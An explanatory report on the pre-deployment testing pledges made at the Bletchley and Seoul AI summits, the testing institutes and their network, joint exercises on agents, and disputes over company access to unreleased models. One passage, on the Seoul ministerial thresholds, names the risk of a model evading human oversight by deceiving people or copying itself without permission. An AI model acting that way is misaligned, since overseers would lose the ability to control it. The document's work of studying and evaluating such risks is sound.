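# Government pre-deployment testing pledges at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits

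## The two summits and the documents they produced

Governments and AI companies met at international summits at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, and made public promises about testing the most advanced AI models before release. The governments planned to build public bodies able to run such tests. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models and, at Seoul, to publish policies on severe risks, including the point at which they would hold a model back. These were political commitments, which create no legal duty. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's testing body with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models, but note that it has "no legal power to compel companies to share models".

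The pledges are spread across five documents with similar names and different signatories, so readers can easily credit a government with one it never made. The clearest example is China, which joined the general declaration at Bletchley but not the statement on testing.

### Frontier models, evaluations and deployment

A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering questions about chemistry. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier models by comparison with "today's most advanced models", and also includes narrower systems, built for one kind of task, that could cause comparable harm. The text that companies signed at Seoul, reproduced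 in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), keeps the comparison but omits the narrower systems.

Neither group set a threshold of computing power or test score above which a model counts as frontier, so the term covers whatever leads the field at the moment. This keeps the texts from going out of date. But the Seoul signatories expressly limited their promises to frontier AI, and a company whose best model trails the leaders by some months could argue that it has no frontier model.

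An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose testers want to know how much a model would help someone attack a computer network. They build a practice network with a known weakness, hide a file inside it and instruct the model to retrieve the file. They run the task many times, make it harder, and count the successes. To interpret the count, they compare it with a baseline, such as an older model's score or the performance of a human expert given the same number of hours. To measure how much the model helps people, they can give the task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and compare the results.

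The AI Security Institute, the UK's testing body, has used cyber evaluations to compare leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu, a Chinese company that signed at Seoul, so whether its pledge covers the model may depend on how far behind a model can be and still count as frontier.

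Results also depend on what testers can use. A publicly sold chatbot may refuse to attack a network. The refusal is evidence that its safeguards hold against that request, but it does not show what the model could do for someone who got around them. Testers therefore often want versions both with and without safeguards. The word "access" covers which model a developer lets an outsider test, when, for how long, and with or without safeguards.

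Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model. Companies usually deploy a model in stages, although the phrase suggests a single moment. Their own engineers may start using it while others are still tuning it. A few selected customers may then get a preview, followed by the general public. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and cannot withdraw them afterwards. A government test in the week before a public launch could therefore come after months of use inside the company.

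Before the first summit, British officials warned that merely developing a high-risk system could do damage if it leaked, was stolen, or "causes harm during internal deployment". The warning appeared in *Responsible capability scaling*, part of the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023. But the Bletchley and Seoul texts do not define deployment. The term is usually taken to mean release to people outside the company, which would let a developer use an untested model internally for as long as it likes, provided it tests the model before release. Whether a preview for a handful of customers counts as deployment remains open.

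### Who met at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 heads of government, ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives took part, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The first day was for open discussion of the risks, and the attending countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration that day. On the second day, world leaders or their deputies met the leading developers at a meeting that produced the plan for testing. The UK government attributed the declaration to the countries attending, but the testing plan only to "a number of countries, together with the companies developing frontier AI".

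The countries also backed a scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the state of frontier AI. They agreed that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host a full summit after that.

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* records that President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired a virtual session for leaders on the first day. On the second day, the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, co-chaired a session for ministers, which people from the United Nations, industry, universities and civil society also attended. The next summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and the Seoul signatories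 made it the deadline for publishing their policies on severe risks.

### Five documents and their signatories

| Document | Date | Who stood behind it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | The risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them |
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies; not China | Testing frontier models before and after deployment |
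| Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent annexed | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; not China | Shared aims for AI governance; cooperation on the science of AI safety |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including Chinese ones | How companies will assess and limit severe risks from their own models |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; not China | Joint work on when a model's risks become severe |

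"Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes" is the British chair's account of what the participants agreed on testing. The ten countries listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Eighteen other countries, including Brazil, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the testing plan. The UK government gave no reason for the smaller group. However, the tests were to cover national security, and the participants wrote of working with governments that had "aligned interests", a phrase the US and China are unlikely to have applied to each other.

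The same ten countries and the EU also backed the Seoul Declaration, whose text is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A wider group backed the Ministerial Statement the next day. It was close to the Bletchley group, but included Mexico and New Zealand and lacked Brazil, Ireland and China. (New Zealand later joined the Bletchley Declaration too, in October 2024.) Representatives of China's government, universities and companies still took part in the safety talks in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

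Companies appear in two of the five documents. At Bletchley, the companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, where Amazon signed as a whole and Google and Google DeepMind signed as one company. Seven more companies also signed: Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the British government added more companies to the list of signatories, and MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

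The company list therefore includes firms from countries that were not part of the government testing plan. This matters because several of the Seoul promises refer to a company's "home government", which the signatories defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The home governments of OpenAI and Mistral were part of the plan. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute have their headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, which signed the Ministerial Statement but was not part of the plan. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai have theirs in China, which had joined only one of the four government documents, the Bletchley Declaration.

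### The British and American institutes

In 2023 few governments employed people who could test frontier models. The UK had set up the Frontier AI Taskforce that year, and it spent four months recruiting a team to assess the models' risks. On the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave the institute's purpose as examining new frontier models before and after release, so that sudden advances would not take the country by surprise. Its first job was to have a testing process ready for the more powerful models expected in 2024. The risks it was to examine ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

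On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference, keeping the abbreviation. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. These claims seem fair for the testing of dangerous capabilities, but they fit less well with the institute's 2023 brief, which included bias, because the government now ruled out bias as a focus.

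AISI is now a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, including France and Japan.

The American institute is as old as the British one. When Sunak launched AISI, he also announced a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, promised that the two would work "in lockstep". The US government later renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In July its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the post (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

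The center's name changed again in the autumn of 2026. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", an instruction that still confuses some of them (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By late October the center was working as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That name appears in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which covered a new test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, developed by the company Scale in partnership with the center. The same Department of Commerce office appears as CAISI in documents from before that autumn.

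It is less clear how independent the center remains. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

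## What governments promised one another

The Bletchley testing statement is short, and almost every promise in it uses a cautious verb and adds a qualification. Governments "recognise" a role or "plan" an investment, but commit to very little outright. Since then, they have cooperated closely on how to test models, but much less on who must test them or what should happen after a bad result.

### The testing statement, clause by clause

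The document is only the host's report of a meeting, which the UK government issued unsigned as a "Statement by the Chair". It refers to the leaders and executives as "the participants", whereas the Seoul Declaration begins "We, world leaders". A host can usually publish such a summary faster than a joint declaration, and can include companies and governments in the same text. But participants can later distance themselves from a sentence in it by pointing out that the chair wrote it. Sunak presented the outcome as an agreement on testing, which overstates what an unsigned summary by the chair can show.

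| Who | Verb | What | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders and companies | "recognised the importance" | Governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models | No date and no division of work |
| Leaders and companies | "acknowledged" | The need to assess new models' risks before and after deployment | No named assessor |
| Leaders and companies | "acknowledged" | Developers' responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests | Deployers and users share responsibility for safety |
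| Governments | "recognise their increasing role" | Seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models | Only models developed in their own countries, and under local law |
| Governments | "plan" | Investing in public testing capacity | "depending on their circumstances" |
| Governments | "will plan" | Sharing the results of evaluations | Where safe, secure and appropriate, with countries where the model will be deployed |
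| Governments | "will plan" | Best practices, staff exchanges, joint research, shared methods and standards | They would only "explore" exchanges; standards would come "in due course" |
| UK | "has launched" | AISI, with a testing process ready for the next generation of models | In time for models due in 2024 |

The companies acknowledged that developers should devise and conduct their own safety tests, but none agreed in this text to hand a model to a government. The participants did mention the "mutual benefit" of working together on external evaluation before deployment.

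In the central clause, governments recognise "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", meaning evaluations by somebody other than the developer. Most of the companies at the session were American, so if each government were responsible for the models developed in its own country, the US would have most of the work and France would handle Mistral's models.

Britain's position is odder because it was building a testing institute, but most of the models it wanted to test came from American companies. The UK government's text addresses this with a reservation that the clause does not affect governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens from models deployed in their countries. This gives Britain a reason to test American models but does not entitle it to receive them before launch.

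The clause on sharing results is more ambitious than its verb suggests. Governments would share results with countries where the model "will be deployed", and the future tense suggests that other governments would hear of a problem before launch. Read literally, the clause would cover most of the world, because the leading chatbots are on sale almost everywhere. How widely governments share results would therefore depend largely on what they consider appropriate.

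The only near-term milestone is the British one, and the UK seems to have met it. Donelan said in April 2024 that AISI was already evaluating advanced AI systems (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung put the total at 16 models by November 2024, a figure that probably includes models already on the market. Ilott was AISI's director and Leung its chief technology officer, so this is the institute's own account.

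### What the text leaves out

The statement does not require companies to submit models for testing, and its only deadline is the British milestone. It also sets no minimum standard for a test, so a government could ask a chatbot a few dozen questions about explosives and claim to have evaluated it.

No one agreed on what would follow a bad result, either. If testers found that a model could talk a novice through making a nerve agent, the statement would not oblige the developer to fix the model or the government to ask for a delay. Ilott and Leung wrote a year after Bletchley that AISI's tests give governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene", so that decision was still open.

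It is also unclear what governments would do themselves. Suppose Mistral is about to release a model. French officials could test it in their own laboratory, which fits the plan to invest in public testing capacity. They could check that a specialist firm had tested it, which fits the clause about "seeing that" evaluations happen. Or they could help other governments write a guide to good testing and leave Mistral to apply it, which fits the plans for best practices and shared methods.

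All of these would be consistent with the statement. The central clause fits best with checking that someone does the testing, whether or not it is a government. But governments gave more detail about their plans to develop tests, and most of their joint work since 2023 has been on developing them. Individual institutes have tested unreleased models where companies let them.

### What the Seoul texts added

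On 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They also expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating tests, so a government could choose some and ignore the rest.

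The leaders ended by declaring a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK government's press release that day was titled *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. That title went further than the leaders' text, but the network did exist six months later.

None of the three government texts from Seoul repeats the Bletchley language about evaluating models before deployment. The leaders commended institutes for work on the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems", which would ordinarily mean released ones. They neither withdrew nor strengthened the Bletchley language, and the Statement of Intent refers back to the document that contains it.

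The Ministerial Statement of 22 May used weaker wording on external evaluations than governments had agreed at Bletchley, where they recognised a role in "seeing that" such evaluations happen. In the Australian government's copy of the Seoul text, ministers recognise a role in "promoting" them, and only for models that could pose severe risks. But 17 countries outside the Bletchley testing plan also made this promise, including the United Arab Emirates, which thereby accepted some role in promoting outside evaluation of models from companies such as G42.

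The ministers' main addition was a plan to agree on shared risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. The plan included defining the capabilities that could take a model to those points. One danger they named was that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. When judging severity, governments might also consider a model's safeguards, its likely uses and how many people it reaches.

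Agreed thresholds would have filled part of the gap left at Bletchley, because testers would have known which results should worry a government. In the UK government's account of the summit, Donelan said that companies would set their own levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". A government could call a risk severe while a company still considered it tolerable, and the ministers did not say whose view should then prevail.

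They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI was still working with industry, academia and other governments "to flesh out specific thresholds". The Paris summit ended without an agreed set of thresholds, and there was still none in late 2026.

### The UK–US agreement of April 2024

On 1 April 2024, seven weeks before Seoul, Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding between the British and American institutes. Donelan told Parliament that it would let them "follow through on commitments made" at Bletchley. But the memorandum, too, consists of intentions. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluations, do joint research, explore staff exchanges and share information.

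The only promise an outsider could measure is to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". This is a modest target after a summit that strongly emphasized testing models before release. A public model was the practical choice because neither institute would need special access from the developer.

The promise to share information covers all the institutes' activities, but only within the limits of national laws and contracts. For example, if a company lent AISI an unreleased model on condition that the results stayed in the UK, AISI could not simply send them to the US government.

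The institutes soon passed their target. Ilott and Leung reported that the institutes had carried out several joint exercises by November 2024, and they went on to test unreleased models together. The partnership has also outlasted changes of government in both countries. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, quotes Herbie Bradley calling it "very robust". Bradley credits Britain's place in Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance that includes the US. He helped set up AISI, so he is not a neutral observer. If he is right about Five Eyes, the partnership depends more on decades of intelligence cooperation than on the memorandum.

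### The international network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, announced at Seoul, began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) says the network builds on the Seoul Statement of Intent. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent and might have expected places in the network. But CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as the final member for the time being. Kenya had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the testing statement, so the network's membership only partly overlaps with the group of countries that supported the testing plan.

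The members described the network as a forum for technical experts and gave it no authority over companies or over one another. The launch announcement, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*, lists four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the American institute.) The US became the first chair. Governments and charities also committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, such as faked images, rather than to testing frontier models.

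The network's most practical work has been a series of joint exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare results. British, American and Singaporean experts led a pilot in time for the launch, using Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. The tests covered harmless subjects: the model's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text. The useful finding was that small differences in how institutes set up a test could change the result, so two governments might disagree about a model because they had prompted it differently.

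Singapore, Japan and the UK led another exercise, published in February 2025, to test whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The US is not on the list, although it then chaired the network.

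By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing agents, models that plan a task and carry it out using software tools, with little supervision. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a two-part project, again without an American institute.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Other models judged whether the two had behaved safely, and people checked the judgements. In their best languages, one model passed about 57% of the time and the other about 35%, whereas pass rates in an earlier exercise on conversation had reached about 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model that behaves well in a chat may behave much worse when it can act.

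The automated judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient for most languages. An institute that relied on them to test a model quickly before launch could miss unsafe behaviour.

The UK led the part on cyberattacks, in which British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-source models through existing hacking challenges. They varied one setting at a time, such as how many attempts an agent had or how much text it could process before stopping. Doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. But the agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those faults may have caused some of the failures, so a government that read only the final score might have underestimated the models.

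UK AISI withheld the models' names because the aim was to improve the tests, not to judge the models. The three exercises carried out the Bletchley plan to "work towards shared methodologies" fairly well. They did little to advance the plan to share results with countries where a model will be deployed, and the network has not reported testing an unreleased model in any of the exercises.

### The network in 2026

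In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK government describes the change as a response to the pace of AI development. The new name also fits the US administration's earlier decision to remove "safety" from its own institute's name.

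The United States stayed in the network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. Two months later, CAISI said in a NIST statement (2026) that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. This doesn't rule out cooperation, but it differs in tone from the "lockstep" that Raimondo had promised in 2023.

The members found it easiest to agree on general principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of consensus. They include that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and report their methods and uncertainties so that others can repeat the work. Most of the points are familiar to people who run experiments. The open questions include what information evaluators should share. More than two years after governments planned at Bletchley to share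 results, their institutes had not settled what they could safely pass on.

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute later proposed that evaluators should explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as dangerous biological data or ways around a model's safeguards. This would serve the public well enough, but governments that want to prepare for a dangerous model may need the withheld details.

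The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first agreed guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a practical manual for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. It explains how to choose a test that is neither too easy nor too hard, and how to guard against a model having seen the questions in training. It also advises on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because testers may otherwise mistake the effect of a badly worded instruction for a lack of ability.

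The manual covers automated tests but not yet attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Ilott and Leung describe automated tests as a way to "get a quick read" on a model, and AISI combines them with expert attacks and human studies when it looks for severe risks. The manual also does not cover how to interpret results, although this was among the network's priorities at its launch. The members plan to work on agents next.

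Other efforts have developed alongside the network. Granados Hernández, in the CEPA article, describes "a cacophony rather than solutions": Japan leads an AI safety project in the G7, the EU has its own rules, and the US has run a classified testing process since June 2026. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network began. The network still had all ten original members in July 2026, but it no longer includes every government with a testing institute.

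Governments returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) uses firmer verbs than the earlier texts. Signatories "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format. They expect the network to help make results comparable. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements.

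If the signatories publish findings in a common format, they will go beyond the Bletchley plan to share them with selected governments. But the Government of the Netherlands lists only nine countries as signatories, and only four of them, Canada, France, Japan and the UK, belong to the network. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the US did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either. The declaration also lacks the shared risk limits that ministers had hoped to propose before the first Paris meeting, 21 months earlier.

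## What access to unreleased models was announced

British ministers announced more access to unreleased models than any company promised in a published document. Sunak announced a deal with three companies in June 2023, five months before Bletchley, and a wider one at the summit. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and critics accused other companies of breaking their word. Much of the evidence on whether they did comes from speeches, parliamentary hearings and anonymous sources.

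### The deal of June 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak at 10 Downing Street in May 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got all three to agree that a government task force could test their latest models before release. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

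The companies could choose whether to give early or priority access. Early access suggests a model that is not yet on sale, but priority access could mean a larger allowance, or a place at the front of the queue, for a model already on sale. A company could therefore keep its promise without showing the government an unreleased model. Sunak said the access would help to build better evaluations and to understand the systems' risks and opportunities. He did not say that the tests would take place before launch, or what the companies would do about the results.

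A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. Tech Monitor asked all three how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, expressing support for Sunak's work but not explaining the arrangement.

Officials did not know what kind of access they would get. TIME reports that the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the deal meant. Officials might get the models' weights, which would let them study a model's inner workings as well as prompt it; a copy to run on government computers secure enough for classified material; or only a link to a model on the company's own servers, where its staff could watch the tests.

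The British government asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and other governments would probably want them too. Officials soon found they could run their tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. They also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, because AISI's work depended on their cooperation.

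Some researchers had worried that a company that saw the test questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The two sides then compromised. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that gives detailed laboratory advice about one virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

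Describing the approach to MPs on 8 November 2023, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, said that governments need, at a minimum, access to a model in whatever form the public will get it (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). If a company plans to sell a chatbot, officials should be able to test the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, officials should test it that way too. If the company plans to publish the weights, officials need the full model.

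This demand is modest for a chatbot, since it does not include a version without safeguards. It is much greater for a company such as Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Clifford added that the UK was still negotiating formal access agreements with the three companies from the deal Sunak had announced five months earlier, in June.

### Six accounts of the Bletchley agreement

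On 2 November 2023 the UK government gave three accounts of the meeting between leaders and companies: the testing statement, the press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, and Sunak's closing speech (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Clifford gave MPs his account six days later. On 9 November, Donelan made an oral statement to the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023) and a written one (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

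| Date | Account | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Testing statement (UK government) | They recognised the importance of collaborating on tests; none undertook to give access |
| 2 November | Press release (UK government) | A "plan" for testing, with a role for governments |
| 2 November | Closing speech (Sunak) | To work together on testing before release, and to "deepen the privileged access" the UK had |
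| 8 November | Clifford's evidence (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee) | To work with governments on tests for the most extreme risks before releasing the next generation |
| 9 November | Donelan's oral statement (Parallel Parliament) | "Government-led testing pre-deployment" |
| 9 November | Donelan's written statement (UK Parliament) | To work with AISI "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models" |

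All six accounts come from the British government or its representative, and they generally became firmer over the week. The testing statement gave governments a role in ensuring that someone evaluated the models. A week later, Donelan described tests that governments would lead.

The companies' own comments were much vaguer. In the UK government press release, Hassabis said he was excited about the launch of AISI and Amodei said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned handing over a model. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned in the same release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

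Sunak's word "deepen" also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already agreed to give the UK some kind of access. The government had announced no such deal with Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection, Mistral or xAI, so it is unclear what existing access they could have deepened. The UK government's summary of AISI's launch named only one company as a partner, Google DeepMind.

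Outside accounts of the agreement differed. The law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that companies had agreed to let agencies in ten countries and the EU test their models. The technology news site UKTN (2023) could not tell whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

The Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to give full access to their models. Clifford pointed her to the testing statement, in which he said the companies "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". The statement contains no such sentence. Clifford may have been describing what the companies said in the discussions, or what he understood the statement to mean.

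Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that all nine companies had signed up, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. He said the agreement was "not a law" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", but he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, said the government wanted its own testers because companies, though already doing a lot of testing, were in a rush to market and should not be "marking their own homework". He said AISI was up and running "in many ways" but would not call it fully operational.

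In the Commons the next day, Labour's Matt Rodda asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, and whether the government had any way to prevent it. Donelan did not describe one. She called the agreement "monumental" and argued that a law would take about a year to pass, while the next models would arrive within six months. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that she gave MPs a similar answer on 13 December, when they asked why the government had not planned an AI bill. The government was therefore using the agreement as part of its case for not legislating yet, and that case was weaker if the companies had promised less than ministers said.

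### Doubts about access in early 2024

By February 2024, the companies wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report summarised for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). People close to the companies pointed out that no law required them to change or delay a product because of a test.

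Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson called pre-deployment access "one of the key agreements companies signed up to". The government also said it would expect companies to act on any risks before launch, but did not claim they had promised to.

AISI already had access to at least one unreleased model. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, also drawing on the Financial Times, identified it as Google's Gemini Ultra. Google DeepMind confirmed it was working with AISI, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. TIME later reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that the test revealed no significant new risks.

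On 17 April Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether AISI had received the access "agreed at Bletchley Park" and whether developers had changed their models at its request. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), she replied that AISI was testing models before and after deployment, "in line with the agreement", but that she could not name them because the information was commercially sensitive. On changes to models, she said only that the government expected "relevant action" where AISI found risks. Her answer was consistent with AISI having tested only one unreleased model from one company.

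Politico's report followed later that month. Besides Google DeepMind, it covered three companies:

- OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models. Four people close to the matter told Politico that neither company had given AISI access to them.
- Anthropic had released its latest models in March without letting AISI test them first. Its co-founder Jack Clark said that the company was working with AISI on how such testing might be done. He called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

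Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to testing by several governments. He told Politico that AI companies could not jump "through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

### Did the companies break a promise?

The accusation depends on four claims: that the companies made a promise, that it covered the models in question, that they owed it to the UK, and that they did not keep it. Each is open to dispute, and the evidence differs by company.

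Evidence beyond the testing statement strengthens the case that the companies made a promise. Sunak thanked "the companies here today" for agreeing to deepen the UK's access. Clifford, who had helped to organise the summit, told a parliamentary committee that all nine had signed up. Donelan put the claim in a written statement to Parliament, where ministers are expected to correct their mistakes. The companies' questions in February 2024 about how long a test would take are further evidence, since a company that had never agreed to one would have little reason to ask.

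OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also part of the June deal. They had negotiated its wording, and TIME reports that their chief executives had agreed in person to give access to models before release. Meta took no part in that deal, so the case against the company depends on what its representatives agreed to at Bletchley.

However, nobody has produced a text in which a company promises to hand over an unreleased model. In an online debate about the accusation, critics looked for the written commitment and found only the testing statement. One thought the government had worded its summary carefully to avoid committing the companies to anything specific. They also noted that Sunak had an incentive to overstate what he had achieved, and could have announced a landmark agreement even if company representatives had only gone along with a general plan for collaboration.

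Others replied that the companies had never denied making the promise, and that if there had been no promise, the simplest response to Politico would have been to say so. People working in AI policy, including some at AISI, had said the commitments existed, and the companies must have known that many people believed it.

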